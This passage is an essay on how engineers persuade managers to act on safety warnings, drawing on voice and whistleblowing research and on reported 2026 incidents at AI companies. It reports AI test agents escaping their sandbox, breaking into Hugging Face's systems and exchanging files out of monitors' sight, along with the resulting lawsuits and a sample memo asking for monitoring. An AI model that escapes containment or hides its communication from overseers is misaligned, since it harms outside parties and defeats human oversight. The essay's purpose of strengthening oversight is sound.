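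Managers make a mistake when they demand a solution before listening. The people who first notice something strange often can't fix it, and may not know what it is. The OpenAI team that saw agents exchanging messages in May 2026 didn't understand what this meant, so it could hardly have designed a fix. Under a strict rule of "no problems without solutions", such a team would have good reason to say nothing. In *Selling Issues to Top Management*, Dutton and Ashford (1993) deliberately treated raising an issue separately from solving it, partly because issues are less well defined than solutions.

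Managers can also discourage warnings by making whoever raises a problem responsible for fixing it. Nieberle and Fladerer advise managers not to assign the work to that person automatically. An engineer who expects each concern to bring another month of unplanned work will probably raise fewer of them. When a warning is only partly understood, it is better for the manager to give someone who knows the system two hours to look into it.

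### The ignored e-mails at OpenAI

OpenAI employees warned executives about monitoring months before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to a New York Times investigation carried by the Indian newspaper DT Next, the employees said the executives answered that the release schedule left no time to slow the tests, and that OpenAI then added no security measures.

Two employees told the newspaper that, apart from the e-mails, workers had raised concerns about the testing for months and had asked about weaknesses in the software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company brushed their questions aside or acted too slowly each time. Warnings about security had also been reaching OpenAI's board for years. Employees said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions,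 while chief executive Sam Altman was not closely involved.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company took all security reports and concerns seriously and had internal channels for safety issues. He added that OpenAI had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing, but recognised "a need to move faster". In the published reply, Pusateri didn't explain why the executives answered the two employees as they did.

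Near and Miceli's model fits the refusal fairly well. OpenAI depended on the tests to release its models on schedule, and the executives gave the schedule as their reason for refusing. The evidence may also have looked weak, because the employees could point to missing monitoring but not yet to an attack. The executives' power didn't help, because they chose not to act. The interviewees in Detert and Treviño's study feared a similar response from senior leaders.

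This fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost every company has a deadline and one can blame dependence for nearly any refusal. A harder test is explaining why OpenAI reacted differently in September, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra over its own researchers' concerns. It presumably wanted to release Astra on time too. But by then its agents had broken into another company's systems, so nobody could call an escape hypothetical, and the government and the press were watching. The explanatory model accounts for the stronger evidence better than for the outside pressure, and a single case can't show how much each mattered.

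The research on threatened managers adds little here, because nothing in the report suggests that the executives felt insecure or thought the employees disloyal. They may have weighed the risk and honestly judged it to be small. Outsiders also don't know how senior the two employees were, whether they proposed a specific fix, or how many colleagues supported them, so they can't tell whether a better memo would have worked.

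The experience of outside researchers who found flaws in OpenAI's security is easier to interpret, and it suggests that good evidence doesn't prevent a defensive first reaction. In July, the security company Hacktron reported that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. This was much stronger evidence than a gap in monitoring, but Stuckey first wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

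In September, the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation reported a bug that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. The report stalled in OpenAI's official bug-reporting programme. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst at the foundation, then contacted friends at the company and Stuckey directly. They responded, the report reached the right engineers, and OpenAI fixed the bug. The evidence hadn't changed, so OpenAI probably acted because Wardle had contacted different people.

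### Agreement without resources

A manager can sincerely agree and still not provide the people or computing power the work needs. OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known example. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team.

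By most standards the team had persuaded OpenAI's leaders. It had a leader at the top of the company and a public promise of a specific share of the company's computing power. But in May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough for its research. Sutskever left too, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

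The wording made the promise easy to postpone. "Secured to date" based the amount on the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, however much it bought later. "Over the next four years" set no minimum for the first year, so leaders could refuse one request after another without clearly breaking their word. OpenAI also didn't specify in the announcement who would decide when the team and a product launch needed the same chips.

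Research on employee voice often doesn't distinguish between managers agreeing with an idea and acting on it. Nieberle and Fladerer point out that the most common measure of managers' endorsement, from Burris's 2012 article, combines agreeing with an idea, valuing it and being willing to take it further. A manager could therefore score quite well without doing anything. Nieberle and Fladerer propose a narrower measure of whether the manager will do what is needed to carry out the idea, argue for it and invest time and resources in it.

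Companies can also invite far more ideas than they act on. The University of Texas at Austin's *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009) reports that Dell's staff had submitted more than 4,800 ideas to an internal website, and Dell had carried out about 150, or 3 per cent. Many of the others may have been duplicates or bad ideas, but Burris warns in the same article that staff who see their ideas disappear will stop offering them.

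When the research lead says "yes, we should monitor these agents", the engineer should ask who will do the work, which budget will pay for the computing power, and whether the tests will be delayed until the monitors are ready. If the research lead can't answer by the next day, the engineer should assume the tests will start on Monday without the monitors.

### A memo for the invented example

The engineer should speak to the research lead first and then send a memo of about a page, so that the lead can forward it to anyone else who has to agree. It could run as follows:

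1. The request: start the larger tests ten working days later and connect the existing monitors to every test agent. The research lead needs to decide by Thursday.
2. What the engineer found: the monitors cover the agents that staff use but not the test agents, and some agents left files where agents on other tasks could read them. Two sample logs are attached, with the name of the safety team member who checked them.
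3. What nobody knows yet: whether the files are harmless leftovers, and whether an agent could get out of the sandbox. No escape has come to light, but without monitors the company might not notice one.
4. The cost: two engineers for ten days, and about a fifth as much computing power as the test agents use. The memo names the budget and shows how the tests could still finish before the release.
5. A smaller option: start on the planned date with a few agents that two people watch constantly, and add the rest once the monitors work. Any attempt to reach a system outside the sandbox stops the whole run.
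6. What would change the engineer's mind: proof that another system already records and checks everything the agents send out.
7. If the answer is no: a short written reason, and the name of the person who accepts the risk.

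## Choosing between moral arguments and the company's interests

The engineer's memo in the invented example covers the request, some evidence and the ten-day delay involved, but it barely explains why an escaped agent would be bad. The engineer could give the research lead three different reasons for the delay.

A *company-interest argument*, often called the business case, is that a danger will hurt the company's finances, legal position, staffing or reputation. The engineer might write, "If an agent breaks into another company's network, we will lose far more than ten days." A *moral argument* is that waiting is right whether or not it helps the company. The engineer might write, "Our mistake would hurt strangers who never agreed to the risk." A *mission argument* is a moral argument based on the company's own values, mission or published commitments, such as "We tell the public that we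 test dangerous models carefully, and we can't see what these agents are doing."

### The best case for each argument

A company-interest argument can unite people who otherwise disagree. Lohmeyer and Jackson's *Vocabularies of Motive for Corporate Social Responsibility* traces the reasons that German business associations, state agencies, unions and campaigning groups gave for corporate social responsibility between 1970 and 2014. The business case became the dominant reason, partly because it was vague enough for each group to interpret in its own way. At an AI company, a lawyer, a sales director and a safety researcher could all want to avoid another Hugging Face without agreeing on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

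Building a business case can also improve the proposal. Schifeling and Etzion (2024) suggest in their review essay, *The business case for sustainability*, that people who look for a profitable version of an idea may find solutions they would otherwise have missed. An engineer who has to fit the monitors into the release schedule might find a quicker way to connect them.

A moral argument covers harm that the company would never pay for. Courts and customers can't take more from a company than it owns, so if a catastrophe killed many people, the company's losses would be a tiny part of the damage. An engineer who fears that outcome is also giving their real reason when they make the moral argument. But a listener can agree with it and still not know what to do. Wellman and colleagues note that a moral objection, unlike most ways of speaking up at work, isn't necessarily constructive.

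An argument from the company's mission is easier to accept than a moral one because the research lead doesn't have to adopt the engineer's values, only to stand by what the company has already published. A manager would also find it awkward to tell an employee that the mission doesn't apply to a particular decision. But the argument depends on what the company has written. A mission may be too vague to support it, and the company can revise its more specific commitments.

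### Why employees talk about money

Many employees appeal to the company's interests when they talk to a boss, even if their own reasons are moral. *Crafting social issues at work* (Sonenshein, 2006) calls this *issue crafting*. *From the Bottom Line of Our Hearts* (Conner, 2007) describes the experiment behind the idea.

MBA students each chose a social issue and explained privately why it mattered to them. Half then read about a company that embraced social responsibility, and the other half about one that avoided it. Each student wrote a memo to a boss, a peer or a subordinate at that company. The memos contained more financial reasons and fewer moral ones than the private explanations, especially when the recipient was a boss or worked at the company that avoided social responsibility.

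Rice Business' *How Employees Shape The Companies That Help Reshape Society* gives the example of a human resources manager who wants to recruit a more diverse workforce to redress past discrimination. By the time she presents it to her superiors, she is probably talking about reaching more customers. According to the article, the more power people have at work, the less the reasons they give publicly differ from their private ones.

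Sonenshein's experiment recorded what students wrote but didn't test whether a boss would have agreed, so the popularity of financial language doesn't show that it works. Rode, Heinz and colleagues (2021), in *How to encourage business professionals to adopt sustainable practices*, found that professionals did expect the business case to engage companies better than an appeal to responsibility.

Employees may also be guessing what their leaders care about. GlobeScan's *Sustainability Professionals See a Divide in How Sustainability Is Viewed Internally* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of sustainability staff regarded their subject as a core driver of long-term strategy, but only 39 per cent thought senior leaders agreed. 74 per cent thought leaders saw sustainability as a matter of risk management and compliance. The figures for leaders come from staff, and the leaders themselves might have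 answered differently.

Sonenshein acknowledged to Conner that issue crafting has drawbacks. People may feel anxious about saying one thing and believing another, and an organisation may not recognise the true reasons for its own actions. The second problem could matter a good deal in AI safety. If the engineer persuades the company to set up the monitors by warning about bad publicity, whoever sets them up may look for behaviour that would embarrass the company and miss the quiet exchange of files that worried the engineer.

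### Four studies of moral language

*The money or the morals* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019) examines which arguments persuade managers to take up social issues, such as protecting the environment or reducing poverty. It defines success as getting a manager to spend time, money, resources and attention on the issue. The American Psychological Association's *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality* (2019) describes the paper's three surveys and one experiment.

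The first survey asked 141 working adults whether they had spoken to management about an important social issue. Almost half had, and they reported how much they had argued that the change was morally right and how much that it fitted the organisation's values. They were most successful when they made both arguments.

In the second survey, the researchers questioned 88 pairs of employees and managers. Employees reported whether they had appealed to values, made a business case or connected the issue to the company's mission. Managers rated how persuasive the employee had been and whether the organisation had responded, so employees weren't grading their own success. Moral language that fitted the mission was associated with more time, money and attention for the issue. Economic language and moral language that didn't fit the mission were less effective.

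In the experiment, however, economic arguments were more persuasive than moral ones. The 170 adults who took part imagined that they supervised staff at a manufacturing company and that an employee had suggested a green technology. They read economic and moral arguments for it and rated how persuasive the employee was. Mayer suggested that participants had answered according to how they thought managers ought to decide. That may be right, but this was the only one of the four studies in which the researchers controlled the arguments. The paper's abstract still describes the experiment as support for its main hypothesis, presumably because moral language was more persuasive when it fitted the company's values than when it didn't.

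The last survey asked 305 pairs of employees and managers to recall an occasion when the employee had advocated for a social issue. Managers reported what they had contributed to the issue and whether they would have felt guilty about not helping. Moral language again worked better when it fitted the organisation's values, and this seems to be because managers expected to feel guilty if they refused. The survey didn't find support for the other explanation, that moral language inspired them to help.

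The differences may have been modest. In *Does the Moral Case Work at Work?*, a set of slides that predates the published research, Mayer (2016) plotted effectiveness ratings on an axis that runs only from 5 to 6, so the best and worst combinations of moral language and fit are at most a point apart. The slides also list "no effect" for the business case, which means it didn't help, but not that it put managers off.

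Surveys like these can't show that the argument caused the result, because employees chose the issue and the argument themselves, and both sides relied on memory. Sonenshein's experiment also suggests how the surveys could mislead. If employees switch to financial language when a boss or company is unsympathetic, financial arguments will be most common in the hardest cases to win. They would then look weak even if they worked as well as any other argument. Many of the requests probably also cost little compared with delaying an AI model.

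Appealing to guilt is risky. A research lead who has run unmonitored tests before may resent a moral argument, much as the participants who had accused the suspect in the police line-up experiment disliked the person who refused to. Anticipated guilt is about a decision the lead hasn't made yet, so the engineer should probably talk about next Monday's tests and not mention earlier ones.

### A cost message that changed behaviour

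Amengual and Apfelbaum's *True motives* (2021) offers better evidence about cause and effect, because the researchers assigned messages at random and recorded what people did. A large university wanted its administrative staff to combine purchases of office supplies into orders of at least $50, which would reduce costs and pollution. Whenever employees opened the purchasing system, they saw that the university cared about "limiting pollution", "limiting costs" or both. The researchers compared purchases from the six months before the experiment with purchases from six months during it, 10,169 in total across 556 offices.

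The cost message led to significantly more combined orders than the pollution message. The message with both reasons tended to fall in between, though its effects were less clear. In two follow-up experiments, people thought the cost message was closer to the organisation's true motive, and they were more willing to combine orders when the stated motive seemed genuine. In *Feel-Good Messaging Won't Always Motivate Your Employees*, Amengual and Apfelbaum suggest that moral messages may work where an organisation has consistently acted on its values, even when that required sacrifice.

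The university was addressing its staff, but the engineer is addressing a superior, so the research lead may well question the engineer's sincerity, not the company's. If everyone knows that the engineer worries about catastrophic risks, a sudden concern for next quarter's revenue may sound less sincere than a plain moral reason. The mechanism that favoured the cost message at the university could then favour the moral argument. This is a guess, since the researchers tested only messages from the organisation.

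Other workplace experiments found that information about costs affects routine choices. Hong, Riyanto and colleagues (2026), in *Making organization's cost salient*, studied university staff who ordered stationery at the university's expense. Staff who saw what the items cost ordered 27 per cent less, mainly because they ordered fewer kinds of item. The comparison group saw no cost information, so the result doesn't show whether a moral message would have done better. *Sustainable behaviour at work* compared e-mails sent to employees who were ordering new cars. Information about cost savings had the strongest and longest-lasting effect on whether they chose electric cars.

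Appeals to money did worse in two experiments outside this kind of routine purchasing. McGill Delve's *Convince small businesses to go green by appealing to their better nature* describes a test of Facebook advertisements for a website on sustainability. Advertisements about helping others or about achievement outperformed those about money by 55 per cent, measured in clicks, though clicking doesn't commit a business owner to anything.

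In the other experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *CEOs Perceived as Moral Rally More Support*, 252 people read one of two reasons for a chief executive's plan to give employees free, healthy meals. They supported the plan more when the reason was the employees' well-being than when it was longer hours and fewer sick days. In a further scenario, a chief executive promised a pay rise and then failed to deliver it. People judged the executive less harshly if the original reason had been fairness. Moral language may make a promise easier to break, so an employee who wins a safety promise made in moral terms should still ask for a budget and a date.

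### When a cause stops paying

Arguing that a cause serves the company's interests can weaken support for that cause later, when acting on it no longer benefits the company. Rode and colleagues recruited 210 professionals from 19 countries, just over half of them managers. One group saw videos and arguments presenting sustainability as good for business, another saw it presented as a responsibility, and a control group saw neither. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Encouraging Sustainability*, participants then considered several investments for an imaginary company. The investments differed in cost, benefit to the company's reputation and benefit to the environment.

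The business case didn't make people more motivated to act. It also won no more support than the appeal to responsibility when an investment would help the company's finances and reputation. When an investment would lose money and bring no reputational benefit, approval fell much more among people who had seen the business case than in the other two groups. Those who saw the business case may have started to consider only profit. But participants were giving opinions about an imaginary company, and nobody had to give up a real budget.

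In *Instrumental Use Erodes Sacred Values*, Ruttan and Nordgren (2021) found a related effect in seven studies with 2,785 participants. After seeing someone use a sacred value for gain, participants regarded it as less sacred. Ruttan and Nordgren call a value sacred if people resist trading it for material benefit, as many do with protecting the environment. In two of the studies, participants were also less willing to donate to related causes, and in another they were more willing to trade the value away. In Ethical Systems' *The Psychological Cost of Companies Sounding Ethical for Money*, Ruttan suggests that the effect might disappear if a company showed intense commitment to the value. Ruttan also admits using bottom-line arguments with business students, because teaching ethics in a business school seems to require them.

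Schifeling and Etzion describe a simpler problem, which is that a business case can be correct when someone makes it and wrong a year later, after a recession or a fall in sales. The rational response is then to drop the project. Suppose the engineer gets computing power for the monitors because customers are nervous after the Hugging Face break-in. If customers stop asking about security, or a rival releases a similar model first, an executive who agreed only because of customers' worries has good reason to take the computing power back.

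They also warn that people can block a proposal by demanding a business case when the benefits are hard to measure. A research lead who asks for the expected loss from an escaped agent may sincerely want the figure, or may be trying to stall the proposal with a question the engineer can't answer. Even a sound business case doesn't guarantee action. In 2009 the consultancy McKinsey identified $1.2 trillion worth of profitable energy-saving measures that nobody had carried out.

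### Why the results differ

The studies differ in who spoke to whom, what the speaker asked for and what the researchers measured.

| Research | Speaker and listener | Request | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues, surveys | Employee to manager | Support for a social issue | Reported success and resources | Moral language tied to the mission did best |
| Mayer and colleagues, experiment | Imaginary employee to supervisor | Green technology | Rated persuasiveness | Economic argument beat moral argument |
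| Amengual and Apfelbaum | University to staff | Larger supply orders | Purchases | Cost message did best |
| Rode and colleagues | Researchers to professionals | Environmental investments | Stated approval | Business case did worst when the company gained nothing |
| McGill Delve | Advertiser to small firms | Visit to a website | Clicks | Moral and achievement messages beat money |

How much a request demands may explain part of the pattern. An employee who combines two stationery orders gives up almost nothing and needs only a believable reason to do it. A manager who gives time and money to a social issue has to justify taking them from something else, and a duty may justify that better than a small saving. The experiment on investments also fits this explanation, since the choice of argument mattered most where doing the right thing was expensive.

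An argument's effect can also depend on the listener's own convictions. Georgia Tech summarises research in which some managers saw an investment in social responsibility expressed in dollars, and others saw it expressed in units such as trees planted or meals served. Managers who personally supported social responsibility invested more when they saw the non-financial units, even when this hurt them financially. The framing made no difference to managers who did not personally support it. Mayer's slides describe a similar split in research on hiring, where the business case for diversity worked better with white men and the moral case worked better with women and members of minorities.

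What each study measured matters because it is easier to approve of an argument than to act on it. Of the studies in the table, only the university experiment and the advertisements recorded what people did, and neither involved a decision similar to postponing a test. The three surveys come closest to the engineer's situation because they involve real employees and managers, but they provide the weakest evidence about cause and effect. So the surveys give the engineer a reason to include a mission argument, but not to leave out the argument from the company's interests.

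### Whether a report can be loyal

An employee who asks to delay a model's release may be told that a loyal colleague would help release it. Participants in Burris's experiment rated people who challenged a policy as less loyal, so the accusation can hurt even an employee who raises concerns only inside the company. Business ethicists have long argued about whether the accusation is fair.

Uys and Senekal (2008), in *Morality of principle versus morality of loyalty*, describe a demanding kind of loyalty, in which employees act in the company's best interests by obeying reasonable instructions, conforming to its values and norms, protecting its reputation and keeping its information confidential. An engineer who reports a danger to a newspaper violates at least the last two of these requirements, but one who sends a memo to the research lead violates none of them, unless keeping quiet is one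 of the company's norms.

The philosopher Ronald Duska argued that employees owe a company no loyalty, because loyalty is appropriate only in relationships that demand self-sacrifice without expectation of reward, and employment does not demand that. *Loyalty in business?* (2002) counters that if this description is read narrowly, loyalty is also appropriate in relationships that don't fit it, and if it is read broadly, employment fits it. But the paper agrees with Duska that loyalty doesn't conflict with a duty to report danger.

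Larmer (1992), in *Whistleblowing and employee loyalty*, argues that whistleblowing is "entirely compatible" with loyalty. He rejects both the view that loyalty has nothing to do with whistleblowing and the more common view that an employee must choose between the employer and the public. His conclusion is easiest to accept when the danger also threatens the company. An engineer who talks an executive out of a ruinous test serves the executive's interests, even though the executive wanted to run it. The conclusion is harder to accept when only strangers would suffer and the company would profit.

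In *Whistle Blowing and Rational Loyalty*, Vandekerckhove and Commers argue that employees should be loyal to the company's explicit mission, goals, values and code of conduct. They call this *rational loyalty*. On this view, an employee who reports a breach of the code is being loyal, even if the report costs the company money. In return, the company has a duty to set up formal ways to report.

This is close to the mission argument and has the same weakness. A manager who thinks loyalty means meeting the release date does not have to accept a philosopher's definition of it. A mission can also support both sides. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. One employee may read that as a reason to slow down, another may read it as a reason to release useful models sooner, and both could claim to be loyal to the mission.

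Expressing loyalty may still help the engineer. *The Whistle-Blower's Quandary* (O'Toole, 2013) discusses research suggesting that organisations can influence whether people report wrongdoing by emphasising fairness and presenting a report as a "greater loyalty". That research concerns what organisations tell potential whistleblowers, so it may not apply to what whistleblowers tell their managers. But the engineer loses little by starting with "I want this model to ship, and I want us to be able to stand behind the tests."

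### Safety frameworks as arguments

Most companies' values are too general to settle an argument about a particular test. Safety frameworks are more specific, so an employee can quote a commitment from one and ask how the company plans to meet it.

The employee should first check that the framework covers the case. The invented company's framework, like the real ones, mainly covers releases. If the engineer calls the unmonitored tests a breach and the research lead finds a clause that permits them, the lead can win the argument without discussing the danger.

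The engineer would do better to argue from the framework's purpose. A company that bases release decisions on test results needs results it can trust, and agents that read each other's files may appear more capable than any of them is alone. Without monitors, the research lead can't tell how much the files helped. This argument appeals to the company's mission and includes a technical point the lead can check.

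Managers are more likely to act on a published commitment when their own evaluation depends on it. In an experiment on an environmental goal, reported in *Talk the Talk or Walk the Walk*, Lee and Hageman found that managers chose more biodegradable production and accepted lower short-term profit when the goal was an explicit part of their performance evaluation, and did the opposite when it was only implicit. A research lead whose bonus depends on the release date may therefore agree that the framework matters and still start on Monday. An executive could help more by making monitored tests one of the lead's objectives than by repeating the mission.

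Companies also revise their frameworks, and OpenAI has said it will revise its own. An employee who relies on a single clause may lose the whole argument if the company changes that clause, though a revision is a good time to propose a rule for internal tests. Where the law requires a company to follow its published framework, as in California, the same clause also supports an argument from the company's interests.

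### Matching the argument to the listener

None of this research took place inside an AI company, so any advice about which argument suits which listener there is inference.

The research lead is responsible for the tests and probably cares whether they are good, so it is natural for the engineer to start with a mission argument about trustworthy results and then give the moral reason in one plain sentence. If the engineer leaves out the moral reason, the lead may treat the monitors only as a matter of data quality and decide that slightly worse data is acceptable this time.

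An engineer may never have met the executive who sets the release date and may not know what that executive thinks about AI risk. In that case, the company-interest argument should probably come first, because it doesn't depend on shared convictions. The engineer then needs evidence that the company would bear the cost, and should add the mission argument so that the case still holds if the estimated cost falls.

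Someone on the safety team who already worries about escaping agents doesn't need to hear about revenue. If the research on managers who support a cause carries over, evidence of concrete harm, such as the number of outside systems an agent could reach, should persuade them better than financial arguments. A purely commercial argument might even put off committed colleagues. *The business case for diversity backfires* (2022) found that when organisations justified diversity by its effect on performance, people from underrepresented groups felt less like they belonged.

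When the engineer doesn't know the listener's views, the company's own words offer some guidance. In an article for Rice Business, Sonenshein advises employees to listen closely to what their company tells itself and others about its values. Employees have more to quote at an AI company whose leaders discuss safety at every staff meeting than at one that mentions it only on its website.

One of the three arguments should lead, and the others can follow briefly. At the university, the message that gave both reasons did no better than the cost message alone. INSEAD Knowledge recommends combining the business case with an appeal to responsibility, as long as nobody hides the trade-offs, but the experiment it describes didn't test that combination.

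Before choosing an argument, the engineer can ask whether the delay would still be worth it if an escape could never harm the company. If so, a memo that mentions only the company's losses leaves out the main reason for the delay, and the research lead could rebut it by showing that the losses would be small. The engineer could write instead: "We base our releases on these tests, and we can't trust a test of agents we aren't watching. If an agent escaped, it could hurt people who never agreed to the risk, and the company would be harmed too." If the lead forwards the memo to the executive who sets the release date, the engineer can revise it to begin with the harm to the company and include an estimate of its size.

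## Showing that a danger would harm the company

The executive who sets the release date in the invented example may know little about agents that share files, but probably knows what two weeks of sales are worth. If the engineer says only that "an escape would be terrible for us," the executive has nothing to compare with a ten-day delay. The engineer has to describe a particular failure, say who could make the company pay for it, and estimate how much the monitors would reduce the chance of it happening.

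Showing that a danger would harm the company was harder before 2026, when employees mostly had to rely on hypothetical failures. Several AI companies have since had real ones. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes expects failures by AI agents to cost investors money through legal liability, tighter regulation, security spending, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. The evidence is much stronger for some of these costs than for others.

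### Lawsuits and inquiries

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026, and California sued the company on November 16. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims, and OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

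The suit's potential cost to OpenAI is hard to estimate for a memo. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), and the suit names two OpenAI entities. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, which OpenAI takes in about every four minutes. If it counted every user whom OpenAI had misled, the penalties could be enormous. An order to hand over profits or stop certain tests might cost more than either, but nobody can estimate that cost yet.

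Inquiries take up a company's time and run up legal fees even if it has done nothing illegal. The office of the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter from several states on August 4. Alabama followed with a subpoena later that month, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long, and The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the agency also intends to make senior executives testify under oath.

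Ignoring warnings can worsen a company's legal position. When Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, the state's Attorney General alleged that the company had disregarded repeated warnings from experts, including its own. If an agent escapes a month after the research lead receives the engineer's memo, the company will struggle to argue that nobody foresaw the danger. A company lawyer will notice this unprompted, so the engineer should keep the memo accurate and leave out the legal risk, because raising it with the research lead would sound like a threat.

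### Clean-up, releases, staff and customers

The cost of finding out what the agents did is better documented. GeekWeek's Polish article *Kryzys bezpieczeństwa w OpenAI. Autonomiczne agenty wymknęły się spod kontroli* reports that OpenAI is searching more than 50 petabytes of data for other unauthorised actions. The computing power costs over $500,000 a day, and OpenAI expects the review to last at least several months. Three months would cost about $45 million. GeekWeek points out that the daily cost is a fraction of OpenAI's revenue, but the review also slows development by taking up hardware and engineers' time.

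The engineer's most persuasive example may be the two weeks of training that OpenAI lost after the break-in. The engineer is asking for a delay of the same length, but OpenAI's pause came after the damage, when it also had to answer investigators.

A company can also lose a product. AFP reported that when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it launched GPT-6.1 Sol instead, at a fifth of the price. The price difference doesn't measure OpenAI's loss, because a cheaper model may sell more.

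Jacob Coxon's resignation shows how a company can lose staff. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Anthropic had about $6.6 million in annual revenue for each of its roughly 5,300 employees, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's close reading of the company's stock-market filing. This figure is an average, so it doesn't measure how much revenue Anthropic lost when Coxon left.

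The evidence on customers is the weakest, and some of it weakens the engineer's case. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the US Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, but the cause was a disagreement over how the military could use Claude, not an accident. OpenAI reportedly told investors in October that its growth had accelerated and its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, less than three months after it disclosed the break-in. An engineer who predicts that customers will leave after an escape can expect the executive to know that figure.

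### What investors have done so far

A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors what could go wrong. Anthropic listed its risks in 93 of the 335 pages of its IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that failing to manage AI safety risks could damage its brand and financial results. An Anthropic employee can now quote that warning to an executive, who will find it hard to dismiss as one researcher's opinion.

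The executive can quote the same filing in reply. Anthropic also told investors that the return on its safety spending was unclear and that its revenue depended on a steady run of new models, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

The warnings didn't deter buyers. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on November 18, and they closed about 17 per cent higher on their first day of trading. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) notes that the sale was the largest stock-market debut on record. Perhaps investors thought the risks were small, or had already allowed for them in the price. But they were reacting to a list of possible accidents, and they could react very differently to a serious accident at a listed AI company.

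OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, that the company had put off its own listing past 2026 because it had work to do on safety. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public* (Raj, 2026) reports that Altman said later that month that OpenAI should first be able to make "confident safety claims", and that going public now could add pressure to put investors' expectations ahead of safety. So safety failures can delay a listing, though the delay did not cut OpenAI off from money, since it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

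### Whether listening to staff saves money

These examples all show what failures cost, but an employee may also want evidence that companies pay less for problems they hear about early. The largest study of this, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), analysed nearly two million reports submitted through the internal reporting systems of more than 1,000 listed US companies. NAVEX, which sells such systems, supplied the data. Companies that received more reports had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts when they had them.

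The two researchers gave figures from an earlier version of the study in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They compared companies whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely a group varies. The heavier users had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9 per cent less in settlements. Over three years the differences grew to 6.9 per cent and 20.4 per cent. Stubben and Welch didn't find that heavier users had more employees reporting to regulators.

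Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits, although they should have had more if the reports only reflected how much was going wrong. Stubben and Welch think managers learn about problems from the reports while there is still time to deal with them.

But the study can't prove that the reports prevented any lawsuits. The heavier users also tended to be more profitable and older, and in a subsample of large companies they were better governed. Well-run companies may encourage reports but avoid lawsuits for other reasons, such as better training or more careful lawyers. To separate these explanations, researchers would need something close to an experiment, in which some companies gained a reporting system for reasons unrelated to the quality of their management.

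The study also covered subjects such as harassment, theft and accounting, which are usually easier to settle than a disagreement about risk. A reporting system may also do little if the company doesn't act on the reports. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) tested such systems in a laboratory when punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, as it usually is in practice. It warns that they can make a company falsely appear to be following the rules.

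The engineer can use Stubben and Welch's findings to argue that the company should welcome reports in general. The findings are almost no evidence of whether this particular delay is worth its cost, and an executive who knows some statistics will object if the engineer claims otherwise.

### How share ownership can discourage reports

The company-interest argument depends on colleagues wanting to protect the company. Many of them own shares in it, but research on financial fraud suggests that ownership can make employees less keen to report a danger early. In theory, it should make them keener, since they would lose money if the danger grew into a disaster.

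*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines how many stock options companies accused of misstating their accounts gave to ordinary employees. An option lets an employee buy a share later at a price set in advance, so it becomes more valuable as the share price rises. While the misreporting continued, the companies granted options worth an average of 2.49 per cent of their shares, compared with 1.62 per cent at similar companies, according to *CFO*. The average was 1.37 per cent where an employee blew the whistle and 2.44 per cent where nobody did.

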